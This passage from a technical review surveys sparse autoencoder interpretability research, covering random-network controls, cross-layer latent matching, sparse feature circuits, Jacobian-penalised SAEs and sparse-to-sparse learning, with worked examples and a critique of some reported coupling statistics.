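The same features are active in the same amounts, along new directions $WD$. In small experiments, a random MLP even seemed to make its inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not settle whether preserving or adding sparse structure matters more in transformers. They conclude that high average interpretability scores do not show that an SAE has found learned computation. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

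### Replies and later controls

A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argues that random networks can score well without having interesting features, because latents that fire on a single token are the easiest to describe and predict. The narrow spread of activations in Heap and colleagues' randomised networks supports this explanation. The discussion also quotes an earlier control by Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights, in which many latents fired on single tokens and the researchers could not make much sense of the others.

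*SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with a different scoring test. The trained network scored slightly higher for interpretability, but the random network did better on a test of whether removing a few latents disrupts one chosen classifier without disrupting others. Linear classifiers trained directly on the residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one, so random layers preserve much of the information about the text that these classifiers need.

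A method that doesn't use SAEs separates trained from random networks more sharply. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches the raw coordinates of the activation vectors for features. In random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, its unsupervised search found none in 200 attempts on each model. In a random Mistral 7B it found one, which fired on unrelated tokens such as "widely" and "installed". The paper attributes the weak signal remaining in the random networks to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random weights.

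### A missing comparison between layers

None of these controls matches latents across layers. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs at many depths but scored each one separately. Work on sparse Jacobians compared trained and randomised networks, but it measured how latents on either side of an MLP depend on one another. No published study seems to report how well dictionaries from successive layers of an untrained network match.

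Such a study could apply the design for separating seed noise from changes between layers to both a trained network and its randomised versions. It would need match rates within each layer, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that few latents recur between seeds on the random GPT-2. This may be because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, each with its own random embedding, while the paper's SAEs had only 16,384 latents to divide among them.

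Suppose the results were these:

| Network | Match across layers | Match within a layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 45% | 75% | 60% |
| Untrained | 8% | 10% | 80% |

The trained network has many more matches across layers, which would show that training creates structure that SAEs reliably find. But a larger share of the features that SAEs can find in the untrained network persists across layers. Copying would then explain well why features persist, but not where most of them came from.

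One could also estimate the effect of copying inside a trained network by taking each token's vector from before a layer and adding the update that the layer computed for a different, randomly chosen token. The updates would keep their usual lengths and directions but no longer depend on the token they are added to. If an SAE trained on these shuffled vectors matched the previous layer as well as one trained on the real vectors, the layer's real computation would not be needed to explain the match.

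### Observations that would support computation

The causal effect of one latent on its successor is better evidence of computation if the effect has to pass through an attention module or an MLP. Suppose a latent contributes 4 to the residual stream. If the next layer only copies that contribution, removing it from the stream lowers the successor by 4, while removing it only from the input to the layer's modules changes nothing. If the MLP creates the successor from the latent, removing the contribution only from the modules' input also lowers the successor.

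Droste and colleagues isolate the MLP in a similar way. They encode the stream after layer 8 twice with the same SAE, once as it is and once without the MLP's output:

$$\Delta z=E(h)-E(h-m),$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $h$ the stream and $m$ the MLP's output. A latent that the MLP leaves alone has a difference of zero. In their smaller run, which removed layer-7 latents, the median effect on the MLP latents in the top-ranked pairs was 40.6 standard deviations. Copying cannot explain this, because the MLP's output does not include the old stream. But a random MLP would also respond to a change in its input, so the effect needs an untrained control or a link to the model's behaviour.

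A feature that keeps its role while its direction changes would also be informative. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe a feature's role from the weights in several ways. They calculate which output tokens its decoder direction promotes and how it would affect the next attention layer, where it can change what a token position attends to or how strongly later positions attend to that position.

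An experiment tested the predictions about output tokens by setting single latents to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a latent that promoted a coherent group of tokens changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing other latents that contributed equally long vectors changed the top token's score by only 0.02 to 0.13.

Two latents with different directions but the same effects are not proof of computation, because a random update could turn a feature by 45 degrees and still leave the old direction for later layers to use. To test for computation, one could split the new direction into a part along the old one and a part perpendicular to it, then remove only the perpendicular part. If this consistently weakened the feature's effect on the output, later layers would be using what this layer had added.

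Finally, a new latent may depend on a combination of earlier ones. To find candidates, Droste and colleagues calculate an interaction score for a stream latent $s$, an MLP latent $u$ and a target with activation $z$:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[z\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[z\mid u]+\mathbb{E}[z]}{\operatorname{std}(z)}.$$

The averages are over tokens on which the named latents are active. Suppose $s$ and $u$ each fire on half of all tokens, independently. If the target's activation is 4 when both fire and 0 otherwise, the top line is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. If each instead adds 2 to the target, the top line is 4 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 0. The score therefore picks out combinations that are more than a sum, but it is still a correlation, which is why ablations follow it.

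### Causal links in sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) connect latents to the model's behavior. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They then treated each latent at each token position as a node in a graph of the model's computation, and included the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes so that the graph leaves out no part of those activations.

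To measure a node's importance, they compare two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The outcome $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a latent with activation $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model runs on the first input, but with $a$ set to the value it has on the second:

$$\mathrm{IE}=m\bigl(x_{\text{clean}}\mid a=a_{\text{patch}}\bigr)-m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

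Thousands of latents would need thousands of runs, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes with $a$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}=\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}}).$$

If a latent for plural nouns rises from 0 to 3 and $m$ initially grows by 0.5 per unit, the simple method gives an estimate of 1.5. But if $m$ stops growing once the activation reaches 2, the true effect is only 1. A slower method averages the gradient at ten points between the two values. Six of the ten points lie below 2, so the average gradient is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Marks and colleagues used the slower method because the simple one underestimated effects in the early layers.

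They estimate links between latents with a similar approximation, which combines how much the upstream latent changes the downstream one with how much that change affects $m$. They then keep only the nodes and links whose estimated effects exceed chosen thresholds. A link between two residual stream latents at the same token position may still be copying. A link into an MLP latent must pass through the MLP, and a link between different positions requires attention, because the residual stream carries information forward only within each position.

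One circuit handles sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. This pathway moves information between positions and combines it with grammatical context, which copying could not do.

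To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and calculate the share of the model's performance that remains:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every node at its average. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on agreement tasks, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The comparison flatters the SAEs, because a single error node can carry a lot of information, and removing the stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuit for relative clauses, which they kept small enough to read, has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. It describes part of how the model chooses the verb.

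### Why a mismatch does not refute a feature

Each layer transforms its input, so computation should produce some mismatch between the features of successive layers. Suppose one latent represents a plural subject, another represents the end of a relative clause, and the next layer combines them into a latent that makes plural verbs more likely. The new latent's direction may not match that of either earlier latent. It also fires on fewer tokens than either, so it could fail a strict test that compares when latents fire. All three latents could still correspond to features that the network uses.

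Liu and Deng's results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that features have to change considerably across layers. In the early layers, many latents respond to a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none promote a coherent group of output tokens. By the last layer, more than half promote a coherent group of output tokens, and hardly any still respond to a coherent group of input tokens. This change would be hard to reconcile with perfect matches from the first layer to the last.

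An unmatched latent could also be an accident of SAE training. One test is to remove its contribution only from the input to the next layer's modules. If other latents' activations then change, and the model's predictions change in a way that fits what the removed latent detects, the network was using that information, even though the next layer's dictionary has no matching latent.

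## Dictionaries trained to connect with the next layer

Several dictionaries can often reconstruct the same activations equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't determine which latents to use. To choose between them, some researchers fit one layer's dictionary partly by how its latents affect, or predict, the latents of the next layer. This training can uncover links that an arbitrary choice of axes would obscure, but it can also create links.

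### Axes chosen by their effect on the next layer

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried this idea without sparse dictionaries. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so one set of axes per layer is enough. Their method first finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary, drops those with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then computes the Jacobian from that layer to the next, which is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. A singular value decomposition of the Jacobian gives new axes, ranked by how strongly they affect the next layer.

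Take an invented layer with directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, followed by a layer with two features:

| Rate of change of | with $f_1$ | with $f_2$ | with $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$g_1$** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **$g_2$** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The new axes point along $f_1+f_2$ and $f_1-f_2$. A unit step along the first changes only $g_1$, by 2.83, and a unit step along the second changes only $g_2$, by 1.41, so there are now two links instead of four. The method drops $f_3$, however much it varies, because $f_3$ affects neither output.

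Bushnaq and colleagues work backwards from the last layer, so each layer's axes depend on those already chosen for the next. In a real network, the Jacobian between layers also changes with the input, so they pool Jacobians from many inputs. The resulting axes are a compromise across those inputs, and the researchers have not proved that this procedure always gives the fewest links between layers.

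They compared these axes with those of principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions only by how much the activations vary along them. For both sets, they estimated the strength of every link between layers and removed the weakest links until performance fell below a set level:

| Network | Links needed, compared with PCA |
|---|---|
| Small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 | Fewer across attention in all five training runs, but across the MLP in only three |
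| Image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons | Fewer at every layer in all five training runs |
| TinyStories-1M, a very small language model | Fewer across attention modules and MLPs |
| GPT-2 small | Slightly fewer in some layers, with noisy results |

The image classifier gave the clearest result. At each layer, the method found a single direction that separates animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the value along this direction to its average for the correct group, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which confirms that the direction represents this distinction.

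In GPT-2 small, the first four directions mostly track a token's position in the text. The others were no easier to interpret than PCA directions, and the links across attention modules and MLPs remained dense. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't achieve its goal on language models. They suspect that it wrongly assumes these models have no more features than dimensions. If a 768-dimensional stream holds thousands of features in superposition, 768 axes are too few to give each feature its own.

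### Penalising links across an MLP

Sparse dictionaries remove that limit on the number of features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs together, one on the input $x$ of an MLP and one on its output $y$. They use TopK activation functions and add a penalty on the links between the two sets of latents:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x})+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y})+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial z^{y}_{i}}{\partial z^{x}_{j}}\right|.$$

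The first two terms are mean squared reconstruction errors. The derivative is the rate at which output latent $i$ changes with input latent $j$ when one decodes the input latents, runs the MLP and encodes the result. With $\lambda=0$, the formula describes two ordinary SAEs.

The penalty can determine which axes the input dictionary uses within a plane. Suppose an output latent responds at a rate of 1 to the direction (1, 0) and not at all to (0, 1). If the input dictionary uses these two directions, the rates are 1 and 0, for a total of 1. If its axes are turned by 45 degrees, both rates are 0.71 in absolute value, for a total of 1.41. Both dictionaries describe the plane equally well, but the penalty is lower for the first, where only one direction affects the output latent.

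With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. Farnik and colleagues compute only the entries between active latents, of which there are 1,024 when $k=32$. In their test, training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two.

On three Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of strong links. With a moderate penalty, the SAEs still preserved the model's predictions almost as well as ordinary SAEs, and automatic interpretability scores were similar. Stronger penalties mainly damaged the output SAE.

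The penalty mostly made the links sparser, rather than just shrinking them all. Farnik and colleagues checked this by measuring the size of the whole Jacobian in several ways, some of which depend mostly on its largest entries. Those measures changed little, whereas shrinking every link would have lowered them. For example, if four links have strengths 4, 1, 1 and 1, halving them all reduces the largest to 2. Reducing only the three weak ones to 0.1 each lowers the total from 7 to 4.3 but leaves the largest at 4.

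A derivative describes only small changes, but Farnik and colleagues found that the Jacobian usually predicted the effects of larger ones too. They lowered input latents by 1, a large step compared with their median activation of 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs, the size of the change in the output latent was close to the prediction. Most of the failures involved output latents that switched off abruptly. The tests covered only pairs in which both latents were already active. An inactive output latent has a derivative of zero by construction, so the penalty does not account for input latents that would switch it on.

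Sparse links distinguish trained networks clearly from random ones, whereas high interpretability scores do not. Farnik and colleagues found far fewer strong links in a trained Pythia than in the same network with re-randomised weights. The penalty also produced a larger relative improvement on the trained network. With ordinary SAEs, the trained network's links were only somewhat sparser than the randomised network's. Training seems to give the MLP a structure that ordinary SAEs only partly capture.

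These links pass through the MLP, so copying along the residual stream can't produce them. The output latent may still represent the same feature as the input latent. One of the strongest links in Pythia-410M connects two latents that both fire just before "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't". Here the MLP probably writes back a feature it received, as Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder experiment suggested MLPs often do.

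Extending the method from an MLP to a whole block is harder because most transformers normalise the vector before an MLP, which makes each number depend on all the others. *SCALAR* (2025) replaces this step with a simpler function, fine-tunes the model to adapt, and includes the residual connection in the Jacobian. Including this connection means that a latent the block only copies also produces a link, so a sparse Jacobian no longer distinguishes computation from copying.

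*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies a similar penalty to a crosscoder, which learns one set of latents for several layers. The penalty discourages interactions between latents inside MLPs, which concentrates the input to each neuron in one dominant latent. Removing the dominant latent reduced the accuracy of the reconstructed computation three times as much as removing the second largest without the penalty, and eight times as much with a strong penalty. But even with every latent in place, the accuracy score fell from above 0.9 at the first layer to 0.13 at the last, so these ratios are hard to interpret at late layers.

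### Predicting the next layer's latents

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, make the next layer's latents the training target. Each layer has an encoder that reads its residual stream, but its decoder predicts the stream after the layer:

$$z^{(t)}=\mathrm{TopK}\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}h^{(t)}+b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}\right),\qquad \hat{h}^{(t+1)}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)}z^{(t)}+b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)}.$$

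In the first phase, 64 latents are active per token, and each layer learns to predict the next layer's vector. The last layer instead learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities.

The second phase allows only 32 active latents and works backwards from the output. The last layer trains first, again on the output probabilities, and then stays frozen. The layer before it makes its prediction $\hat{h}^{(t+1)}$, and the frozen encoder turns this into predicted latents $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$. Training minimises their distance from the latents that the same encoder finds in the real vector:

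$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)}=\left\|\hat{z}^{(t+1)}-z^{(t+1)}\right\|_2^2.$$

That layer then freezes too, and the procedure moves back one layer. If the real vector activates latent 5 at strength 2 and latent 9 at strength 1, while the predicted vector activates only latent 5, at strength 1.5, the loss is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The prediction has to preserve the details that the next dictionary uses, but may get other parts of the vector wrong.

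Kaneko and colleagues tested this on eight models: GPT-2 small, medium and large; Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B; Gemma-2-2B; and Llama-3.2-1B. They reimplemented seven other methods for comparison. Three work on one layer at a time: ordinary SAEs and TopK SAEs, which rebuild a layer's activations, and transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input. Cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders cover several layers at once. The end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues are trained to preserve the model's output. The shared encoder method uses the same encoder at every layer but a separate decoder for each.

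### Measuring how concentrated the links are

To compare the methods, Kaneko and colleagues multiply the encoder of one layer by the decoder of the layer before:

$$M^{(t)}=W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t+1)}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)}.$$

The entry $M_{ji}$ of the coupling matrix is the dot product of latent $j$'s encoder direction and latent $i$'s decoder direction. It shows how strongly latent $i$'s contribution would push latent $j$ towards firing. The matrix leaves out biases and the competition between latents under TopK, so it describes potential links rather than measured effects.

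Each column contains all the links from one latent. Suppose a column contains 1.2, −0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Ignoring signs, the total is 2, so the links have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The top-five share is the sum of the five largest, which here is 1 because there are only five. The effective rank describes how many links the column seems to have:

$$R=\exp\!\left(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\right).$$

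For these shares, the sum in brackets is about 1.16 and the effective rank is about 3.2. The effective rank would be 5 for five equal links and 1 for a single link. A higher top-five share and a lower effective rank both mean that each latent is linked mainly to a few others.

The averages for GPT-2 Small are:

| Method | Top-five share | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 0.185 | 56.29 |
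| Ordinary SAE | 0.206 | 51.19 |
| TopK SAE | 0.245 | 38.91 |
| Transcoder | 0.268 | 35.41 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.298 | 31.19 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.315 | 28.41 |
| Crosscoder | 0.345 | 25.59 |
| Sparse-to-sparse learning | 0.495 | 16.21 |

Sparse-to-sparse learning had the most concentrated links on all eight models. Part of its lead over ordinary SAEs may arise because its decoder predicts the vector after the layer, while an ordinary SAE's decoder rebuilds the vector before it. The ordinary SAE's coupling matrix therefore leaves out everything the layer adds. This difference does not explain the new method's lead over transcoders.

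The shared encoder ranks last, although each latent keeps the same number and encoder direction at every layer. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that shared numbering doesn't ensure that latents correspond meaningfully, and suggest that one encoder has to compromise between layers. Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE, which also shares its decoder, reconstructed every layer well, so not every shared dictionary does badly.

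### Do the shares make sense?

All these shares are surprisingly high. In GPT-2 Small, each dictionary has 12,288 latents in a 768-dimensional space. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.029 here. Most links are therefore weak, but each latent has so many that their absolute cosines add up to about 350.

Suppose all directions have length one and a latent has five perfect matches in the next layer, each with a cosine of 1. Together they contribute 5 to a total of about 359, so the top-five share is 1.4%. To reach the 20.6% reported for ordinary SAEs, the five links would have to average about 18 each, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. The reported effective rank of 51 is just as puzzling, because random directions would give about 9,300.

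Learned directions are not random, so the background could be lower. But if the encoder and decoder directions have length one and the encoder directions cover the space evenly, the top-five share can't exceed 31%. The squared cosines between the encoder directions and any decoder direction then add up to 12,288/768 = 16. The absolute cosines add up to at least 16, because no number between 0 and 1 is smaller than its square. The top five add up to at most 5, so their share is at most 5/16. Reaching that limit would take 16 copies of each of 768 perpendicular axes. Sparse-to-sparse learning has a reported share of 49.5%, which is above the limit.

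Kaneko and colleagues normalise only the decoders, so the encoder directions need not have length one. Making all of them longer would not change the shares, because the background would grow too. A few very long encoder directions could raise the shares, but then most latents would have the same few strongest targets. The shares could also be high if most encoder directions had shrunk almost to zero, but then nearly all of the dictionary would be almost unresponsive. With five perfect matches, a share of 20.6% would allow only about 670 random directions of normal length, and a share of 49.5% only about 180.

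The trend across models is also odd. At a fixed ratio of latents to dimensions, the random background grows with the square root of the dimension, from about 350 for GPT-2 Small to 460 for GPT-2 Large. This should lower the top-five share, but the reported value for ordinary SAEs rises from 0.206 to 0.231.

The paper's formulas add up the links to all latents in the next layer, with no threshold to remove weak ones. Kaneko and colleagues don't explain how the shares become so large. If they used an unstated threshold, that might explain the shares, and the ranking of the methods could still be informative. But with the measures as defined, it is unclear how ordinary dictionaries could produce these figures, and someone would need to recompute them from the trained weights.

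### What the other tests add

Even if the shares are right, they are partly circular, because sparse-to-sparse learning trains each layer to predict the next layer's latents, and the coupling matrix then measures how closely the two sets of latents are connected. Kaneko and colleagues concede this. They use the coupling measures to check that training had its intended effect, and treat the ablation and steering tests as their main independent evidence.

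One of their controls shows how easily training can produce concentrated links. It learns a direct map from one layer's latents to the next layer's, without predicting the residual stream in between. Its average top-five share across the eight models was 0.766, compared with 0.537 for sparse-to-sparse learning. They also measured how well a linear model could predict the next encoder's values, before TopK, from the current ones. The linear model explained 31% of the variance with the direct map, 59% with the full method, and 32% with the old residual stream copied forward without any learning. The direct map therefore had the most concentrated links but made the two layers' latents no more predictable from each other than copying did.

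A second control, on GPT-2 Large, continued from the same first phase for the same number of updates but kept predicting the next layer's full vector. It explained 37% of the variance in this test, compared with 60% for sparse-to-sparse learning, so the improvement comes from the new target rather than extra training. The new target reduced accuracy only slightly, raising the unexplained share of the next layer's vector from 13.7% to 14.2%.

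In the ablation test, Kaneko and colleagues replaced one layer's output with the prediction from its latents. They removed the one, two, four or eight most active latents and measured how much further the model's output probabilities moved from the original. The average effect was 0.216 for sparse-to-sparse learning and 0.185 for end-to-end SAEs, although the effect was larger for end-to-end SAEs on Pythia-160M. In GPT-2 Large, removing the most active latents changed the output 1.5 times as much as removing other contributions of similar size.

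In the steering test, Kaneko and colleagues changed latents at every layer to make generated text more positive or negative, or to make truthful answers more likely. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the strength of each method until all changed the output probabilities by the same amount. Sparse-to-sparse learning had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every baseline in 12. On GPT-2 Small, it shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.167, compared with 0.155 for end-to-end SAEs and 0.124 for ordinary SAEs.

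The truthfulness results are harder to interpret because the reported accuracy gain for GPT-2 Small, 0.347, has no unit. If it is a fraction, a small change in the output probabilities raised accuracy by almost 35 percentage points. If it is in percentage points, the gain is about half a question on a 163-question test.

The ablation and steering tests suggest that the latents matter to the model's output, but they don't show that latents in successive layers correspond. A dictionary could be excellent for steering even if each latent affected hundreds of latents in the next layer. A direct test would be to remove one latent and check whether its strongest targets in the coupling matrix change more than other latents do.

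A small test of meaning is more relevant. Kaneko and colleagues took 50 latents from layer 17 of GPT-2 Large for sparse-to-sparse learning and 50 for end-to-end SAEs, and paired each with its strongest target in the next layer. One language model described the latents from text that activates them, and another judged whether the two descriptions in a pair referred to the same concept. The judge found a match in 72% of the pairs from sparse-to-sparse learning, 48% of those from end-to-end SAEs and 2% of random pairs. The low rate for random pairs shows that the judge did not treat every similarity of topic as a match. The result is also evidence against the explanation that a few long encoder directions produce the high shares, because the descriptions would rarely agree if most latents had the same few targets.

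### Finding alignment and training for it

A match between two dictionaries fitted independently is evidence that the layers have something in common, subject to the problems of copying and shared starting weights. If researchers instead train the dictionaries to agree, a match shows that the two layers can be described in a way that makes them agree. This can still be informative about the network if the description remains accurate and the same training fails on a suitable control. Farnik and colleagues provide such a control for sparse links across an MLP by comparing trained networks with randomised ones. Kaneko and colleagues used only trained models, so it is unclear how well their method would align the layers of a random one.

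Training for alignment is most justified when several dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well and alignment is used to choose among them. In the earlier example of two layers that share a plane, rotating one set of axes reveals the match without worsening either reconstruction.

This training is riskier when the next layer computes something new. In the earlier example, a layer (here layer 6) combines a plural subject and the end of a relative clause into a feature for a plural verb. Suppose layer 5 represents each input at strength 1 when present, along perpendicular directions. A layer-5 encoder that adds the two strengths and subtracts 1.5 gets 0.5 when both are present and −0.5 when only one is. It can therefore learn a latent for the combination, which fires on exactly the tokens where layer 6 will compute the verb feature. Training to predict the layer-6 latent rewards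 this solution. The two latents would match almost perfectly, and the verb feature would seem to exist one layer too early.

Braun and colleagues considered a related problem with end-to-end training, in which SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output. Under Goodhart's law, preserving the output might stop being a good measure of an SAE once it becomes the training target. They argue that training for it directly makes sense because an explanation of a network ought to account for what the network does. The same defence doesn't carry over to alignment, because a good description should show a mismatch between layers wherever the network has dropped a feature or computed a new one.

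At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an end-to-end SAE with 27.5 active latents per token preserved the model's predictions about as well as an ordinary SAE with 69.4. But the end-to-end SAE reproduced later layers' activations much less accurately, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different, unintended computations. When Braun and colleagues also trained the SAE to preserve those activations, most of this difference disappeared, and the SAE still needed only 36.8 active latents.

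To test a feature that seems to appear too early, one could replace the outputs of layer 6's attention module and MLP with their averages, while leaving the residual stream from layer 5 unchanged. If layer 6 only copies the verb feature, the layer-6 latent should keep firing. If layer 6 computes it, the layer-6 latent should stop firing while the matching layer-5 latent, which reads the stream before the change, stays active.
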